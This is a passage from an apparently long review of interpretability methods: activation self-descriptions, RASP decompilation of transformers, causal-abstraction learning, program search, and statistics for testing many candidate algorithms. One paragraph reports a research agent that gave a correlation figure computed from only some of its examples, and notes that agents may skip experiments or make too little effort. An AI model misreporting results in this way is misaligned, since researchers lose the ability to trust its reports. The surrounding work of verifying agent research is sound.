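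$$\text{share recovered} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. The share reached 0.6 to 0.8. A high share doesn't guarantee that the descriptions mean what they appear to mean, because the two copies could develop a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the share only slightly, which is good evidence against such a code.

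The most useful result came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of its activations mentioned that language long before the model began to use it, often before anything in the prompt could have suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They found such examples in the training data, which confirmed the hypothesis independently of the descriptions.

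Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. For the couplet about the carrot, the description at the line break mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse and made matching changes elsewhere. They then converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model ended the line with the new rhyme about half the time. Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the change might simply have made that word more likely.

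A second edit avoids this objection. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, and had a larger effect than a random change to the activations. The edit didn't mention any number the model might output, so this is better evidence that the description captured something the model used.

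The descriptions also contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and true claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could read. It is uncertain whether the same patterns hold for claims about the model's reasoning, which matter most for finding an algorithm.

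### Choosing between the sources

Researchers usually write their hypotheses as algorithms, which is a large advantage. The four price algorithms, for example, make exact and conflicting predictions about particular swaps. HYVE produces a sentence about each component, and an autoencoder produces a paragraph about one activation, so someone still has to translate these descriptions into variables and rules. Language models may not do this consistently. In the SPECFORM trial, one model's program for a theory did not help identify the other model's program for the same theory. Automatic search avoids this translation because it produces programs directly.

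Self-descriptions can raise possibilities nobody was looking for, such as the model's early fixation on Russian. Agents are useful mainly because they can do a lot of work. It is less clear that they bring new ideas, because an agent that gives a good explanation may be recalling a published one.

Testing more hypotheses also raises the chance that a false one passes by luck, so making hypotheses easier to generate is useful only if testing improves too. Agents may already help more with testing than with proposing hypotheses. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built an agent that reruns the code behind interpretability research and checks whether the results support the claims. On 30 projects, ten by people and twenty by agents, it found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers had found, and 51 that they had missed. More than 90% of the projects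 had at least one problem that affected whether others could reproduce the results. The standard was strict, because a project failed a check if it failed in any one of three runs.

In one case, a research agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit's outputs and the full network's, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had calculated its figure from only some of the examples. Nobody could have discovered this from the report alone. When Bai and colleagues prevented their checking agent from running code, it agreed with human reviewers far less often.

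Rerunning an agent's code can't reveal experiments that the agent chose not to run. If an agent reports no support for a hypothesis, the hypothesis may be false, or the agent may have lacked the ability or made too little effort to find the support. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by including networks built from known programs, without telling the agent which ones they are, and checking whether it finds the programs' variables.

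## Extracting algorithms from weights and searching over programs

Some methods produce a formal algorithm without starting from a verbal hypothesis. They either derive it from a network's weights and activations or search many programs for one that gives the same outputs as the network. Researchers don't have to think of the right algorithm beforehand, but these methods either make strong assumptions about the network or generate so many candidates that some pass tests by chance.

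### Turning a transformer into a program

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced the RASP language in 2021 to write down what transformers compute. A RASP program works on all positions of the input at once, using three main kinds of operation:

- **Select** compares positions with one another and marks the pairs that match.
- **Aggregate** gives each position the average of the values at the positions it has selected.
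- **Element-wise operations** change the value at each position without using any other position.

Attention performs the first two, and the MLP layers perform the third. This program finds the most frequent letter in a word:

```
shares = aggregate(every position so far, token)
scores = project(shares)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

"Project" gives every possible output a score, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. For "banana", the shares are 1/2 for "a", 1/3 for "n" and 1/6 for "b", so the program outputs "a".

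Researchers could already build a transformer from a RASP program, which is where the networks in the HYVE benchmark came from. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, went in the opposite direction and recovered programs from small transformers that had learned their tasks from examples. Their method has three steps:

1. Rewrite the whole network as an equivalent program in a dialect of RASP.
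2. Remove every line that has little effect on the output.
3. Replace the remaining learned parts with named operations from a library, such as "the two tokens are equal", wherever the program still behaves like the network.

Transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales activations at several points by an amount that depends on the activations themselves. The method replaces this with a fixed rescaling, so the rewriting is exact if and only if the replacement doesn't change what the network does.

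### Why the full program is so long

To keep the program readable, Huang and colleagues split the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs, into separate variables, one for each route by which information could have reached it. The program starts with two variables, the token and its position. Each attention head makes a new version of every existing variable, so a layer with four heads multiplies the number of variables by five. The MLP layer then processes each variable separately, which doubles the number. A head chooses where to attend by comparing the residual stream at two positions, which takes a "select" line for every pair of variables.

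The code that Huang and colleagues use to count lines gives these figures for a network with four layers:

| Layer | Variables before | "Select" lines | Other lines | Variables after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 1,600 | 180 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 160,000 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 16,000,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 |

Another 20,002 lines produce the output, bringing the program to 16,201,616 lines. It matches the network exactly, but a reader can't learn anything from it. To avoid writing out the full program, the pruning step removes whole groups of lines before expanding them. For a network of this size that had learned to find the most frequent letter, pruning left only three lines, which are equivalent to the program above. For a one-layer network that had learned the same task, pruning reduced 56 lines to the same three.

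### What the decompiler recovered

A longer example comes from a network that copies a list in which no item appears twice. In simplified notation, the recovered program is:

```
before = aggregate(select(position just before this one), token)
next = aggregate(select(positions where before == this token), token)
scores = project(next) + bias
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just output 23. The variable `before` labels each position with the token that precedes it. The program finds the position labelled 23 and outputs the token there, which is 6. The bias makes it output an end marker when nothing else is left to copy. This is the mechanism of the induction heads described earlier. Researchers at Redwood needed several rounds of revision to describe it in a language model. Here the method found it automatically, although in a much simpler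 network trained for a single task.

Huang and colleagues call a program faithful if, on at least 90% of inputs, it makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counted during training. They chose the 90% threshold by common sense, and they take the shortest program that reaches it. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens and compared with the programs on inputs of up to 150.

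The researchers expected success only for networks that also perform well on inputs longer than those in training, because earlier work had linked this ability to short RASP programs. For each task, they kept the network that coped best with longer inputs:

| Tasks | Coped with longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not cope | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
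| 17 formal languages, such as nested brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which the method failed were binary addition, copying a list with repeated items, and deciding whether a list contains an even number of ones. Huang and colleagues regard these failures as a finding about transformers rather than a fault of the method. A network might have no short program because it relies on many special cases.

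That is plausible, but the five failures among networks that coped with longer inputs suggest another cause, since all five needed their original layer normalisation. For example, the method recovered programs for brackets nested up to 2, 4 and 12 deep but failed for a depth of 3. A network that handles depth 3 perfectly could well use a similar program, so a failure to decompile is weak evidence that no short program exists.

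A separate test checked whether the failures were due only to erratic behaviour on long inputs. It used six networks that were nearly perfect on lengths up to 50 but poor on longer ones, and required a match only up to 50. Three of the six could then be decompiled.

They also trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks, changing only the random starting weights.

| Task | Coped with longer inputs | Decompiled | Different circuits | Different programs |
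|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Three interleaved lists of bits | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no item repeated | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Copying, no pair repeated | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |

Handling longer inputs is therefore strongly but not perfectly linked to having a short program. The first two rows are also relevant to underdetermination. Seven different circuits implemented the same program, because the program doesn't specify which head or layer performs the computation.

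Each variable in a decompiled program starts out as a known part of the activations, so the program comes with a mapping to the network that a program fitted to outputs lacks. The 90% criterion still compares only outputs. A test of the variable `before` itself would swap its value between two runs and check whether the network and the program change in the same way.

### Learning the variables from activations

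Decompiling depends on the transformer's particular design. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) ask when a high-level model can be learned from measurements of any system with many small parts, such as neurons. Their central assumption is that these parts affect one another only through a few hidden factors.

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 feed a factor P, and neurons 2 and 3 feed a factor Q. P feeds neurons 4 and 5, and Q feeds neurons 5 and 6. From data, we might learn which neurons affect which:

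| | Affects 4 | Affects 5 | Affects 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Neuron 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Neuron 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

The row for neuron 2 is a combination of the other two rows, so two factors are enough. We can read their effects from the rows for neurons 1 and 3 because neuron 1 feeds only P and neuron 3 feeds only Q. Saulus and colleagues call such neurons anchors. On the output side, neuron 4 is an anchor for P because only P feeds it, and neuron 6 is likewise an anchor for Q.

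They prove three main results:

- If the neurons interact only through the factors, a model made of the factors alone is a causal abstraction of the neurons.
- If every factor has an anchor on both sides, the table determines how the factors connect to the neurons, apart from the order in which we list them.
- If every factor is also a weighted sum of its neurons, its values are determined up to a change of scale and an added constant. Without a restriction of this kind, any reversible relabelling of the values fits equally well.

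Learning the table from data requires further assumptions, including that no unmeasured cause affects several neurons and that effects don't cancel out. It also requires knowing the number of factors.

In simulations that met the assumptions, with at least one of the two directions (neurons to factors or factors to neurons) linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Deliberately mixing the true factors together still left correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 in a representative set of these simulations, which makes the 0.83 less impressive.

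Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to decide whether a number below one million is divisible by 6, and looked for three factors in their 96 hidden units. The natural method is to check divisibility by 2 and by 3. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On a measure that also detects non-linear relationships, the match with divisibility by 3 was only 0.32, while irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7 reached at most 0.14. The networks may use some other method for 3, or the search may have missed the variable. Like the results of a probe, these comparisons are correlations. Saulus and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the network's answer changes accordingly when a factor is changed.

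### Supplying some variables and learning the rest

A researcher who is sure of only some variables can use the method in *Learning Sufficient Extensions of Linear Causal Abstractions* (Massidda, Bacciu and Magliacane, 2026). The researcher specifies a few high-level variables, typically a cause and an effect of interest, by listing the low-level variables that make up each one. The method then adds the missing high-level variables.

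The method finds missing variables by looking for common causes. If some neurons influence both of the supplied variables and no high-level variable represents those neurons, the two variables may vary together for a reason that the high-level model leaves out. The method adds only the variables needed to prevent this.

Several answers can meet this requirement. In one example, neuron 1 feeds neurons 2 and 3, which both influence the two supplied variables. We could combine neurons 2 and 3 into one new variable. We could also give each its own variable, but then neuron 1 would need one too, because it is a common cause of both. The first solution adds one variable and the second adds three, and we could not drop a variable from either.

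Data can narrow the choice. Two neurons can belong to the same new variable only if their direct effects on the supplied variables are in the same proportion. Suppose neuron 2 has effects of 2 and 4 on the two supplied variables, and neuron 3 has effects of 1 and 2. One variable, equal to twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, captures the effects of both. If neuron 3's effects were 1 and 5, no single weighted sum would work. Massidda and colleagues prove that at most one solution satisfies a stricter condition, which also requires different new variables to have effects in different proportions. Their algorithm finds that solution if it can estimate the effects exactly.

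The method needs the complete graph of low-level causes, which researchers have for a neural network. It also requires every effect to be linear, which is a much bigger obstacle, and the experiments use only simulated data. Even without these limits, the method would suit only some hypotheses about algorithms because it adds common causes rather than intermediate steps. If a researcher supplied the price and the answer in the price task, the method would not add a check of the lower limit between them unless that check fed two of the supplied variables.

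### Searching for programs that fit behaviour

Another approach is to search over programs directly. Michaud and colleagues (2024) turned small recurrent networks into Python programs by working from the networks' hidden states. Castro and colleagues (2025) instead fitted programs to the recorded choices of people and animals. According to *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), they used a language model to modify existing programs, and the search favoured those that gave the observed choices a high probability.

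*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to language models playing rock-paper-scissors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT 5.1 and two other models played games of 300 rounds against 15 bots, as 411 people had done in an earlier study. Every bot has a pattern that a careful player can exploit. For example, one bot usually plays the move that beats its opponent's previous move.

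The search starts with a program that gives each move a probability of one third. A language model sees a sample of earlier programs with their scores and changes one to try to improve its score. The search fits the new program's parameters to half of the games and scores how well it predicts the other half, then swaps the halves and repeats. A second score, based on the number of operations and quantities in the code, favours programs that are easier to read.

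For both people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the simplest of the best programs learns from past rewards and predicts the opponent's next move. Gemini's program predicts the opponent in a more elaborate way and also learns from what the moves it didn't choose would have earned. Wang and colleagues see these differences as an explanation of why the strongest language models win more often than people.

They also warn that the programs may not match the real causes of the behaviour. A program fitted to choices has no mapping to a network's activations, and behaviour alone can't distinguish it from other programs that predict the same choices. To test whether the program describes what happens inside a network, a researcher would have to map part of it, such as the predicted next move, to activations and check that mapping with swaps. Of the four models in the study, outsiders could do this only with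 GPT OSS 120B, whose weights are public.

The search is also not entirely free of human ideas because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the language model can draw on existing theories of how people play such games. It may therefore share the bias of researchers who write candidates by hand.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) searches for programs that reproduce wrong answers to puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, from which the solver must infer a rule and apply it to a new grid. For each wrong answer, a language model edits a few lines of a program for the correct rule, and the method keeps the edited program only if it outputs exactly that wrong answer. The method found programs for about half of the wrong answers, both from people and from language models.

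An exact match with a whole grid is a demanding test, but there are three reasons for caution. The language model is given the wrong answer when it writes the edits, so it can copy a colour from that answer directly into the program. The successful searches found a median of two programs for each wrong answer by a person. And of the human errors for which a program was found, only 23% had one that reproduced at least one of the examples the person had seen. One such program chose the rightmost object instead of the rarest, which worked for the first two examples but not the third. Someone could plausibly have had this rule in mind, but that is less plausible for a program that contradicts every example. LeGris and colleagues say that their programs don't describe how a person arrived at a rule.

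### Thousands of candidates and false positives

Automatic search makes it easy to test thousands of algorithms against the same network, but a good score is weaker evidence when so many are tested. Suppose a search proposes 10,000 algorithms, one of which is right, and each wrong algorithm correctly predicts the result of a swap half the time by chance. If we test each algorithm on 50 swaps, a wrong one has only a 0.33% chance of scoring 70% or more. With 9,999 wrong algorithms, about 33 will score that high. Even if the right algorithm does too, an algorithm with such a score has only about a 3% chance of being the right one. If the results are independent, the best wrong algorithm will usually score at least 76%.

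This problem is more serious when a wrong candidate can pass easily. It matters little for the decompiler, because a wrong program has almost no chance of matching a transformer at every position on 90% of its inputs by luck. A wrong candidate is much more likely to pass by luck when the score is based on a few dozen yes-or-no answers.

The simplest remedy is to demand stronger evidence from each candidate. If we accept a 5% risk of error for one algorithm, we can divide it by 10,000 and allow each algorithm a risk of 0.0005%. A standard formula gives the number of swaps needed to estimate an IIA to within $\varepsilon$ with a risk of error $\delta$, when there are $K$ candidates:

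$$n = \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 5 percentage points, testing one algorithm takes 738 swaps, while testing 10,000 algorithms takes 2,580 swaps each, or almost 26 million in total. The number per algorithm rises only about three and a half times because it grows with the logarithm of the number of algorithms, $K$.

Most of that effort would go to algorithms that are obviously wrong after a few dozen swaps, so researchers would rather look at the results as they come in and stop early. The formula doesn't allow this because it assumes the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance. Someone who keeps checking has many chances to stop when the results look good by chance.

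In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Amir Asiaee adapts intervals that stay valid however often the researcher checks the results. One construction assigns an imaginary gambler to each possible value of the true score. Each gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against that value after every swap. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. We can therefore reject a value as soon as its gambler has 20 units, and the remaining values form the interval. With 10,000 candidates, dividing the 5% risk among them as before raises the threshold to 200,000 units.

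This kind of interval can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Asiaee tested a circuit of 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on the task of naming who receives something. It took 102 runs to establish that restoring these heads recovers at least 90% of the normal behaviour, compared with 1,875 using a simpler interval that is also valid at any time.

Researchers may also want to focus on swaps that look likely to fail. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* allows this if they still draw some swaps from the original distribution and weight each result to correct for the uneven sampling, so that the score still refers to the original distribution. In one experiment, focusing on likely failures raised the number of trials needed to confirm a high score from 64 to 131, so it is more useful for finding counterexamples.

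None of this determines which swaps should count. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a version that kept half the units in one layer. The two agreed 99% of the time when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. Valid statistics also can't separate two algorithms that both deserve a high score, as happened in the XOR networks.

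### Programs that nobody has put into words

A verbal hypothesis is only one way to arrive at something testable, because a program can make predictions and pass tests without anyone describing it in ordinary language. An interchange intervention, for example, needs variables, values and a mapping, and it works the same whether a variable is called `before` or `a1`.

Someone still has to interpret the result before using it, and some automatic methods leave more of this work than others. The decompiler's variables are easy to read because they refer to tokens and positions, but its program for sorting numbers contains a step that matched nothing in the library. Huang and colleagues had to feed this step sample inputs to learn that it picks out the strongest candidate, or signals the end of the list when there is none. The factors in the divisibility networks came without labels, and the researchers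 could recognise one as "divisible by 2" only because they already had that idea to compare it with.

As with "plan" and "believe", describing a program in words can add claims that its code doesn't support. Wang and colleagues describe part of the rock-paper-scissors programs as a model of the opponent, and relate it to the ability to understand other people's beliefs and intentions. The programs are only rules for predicting which of the three moves comes next, based on earlier moves.
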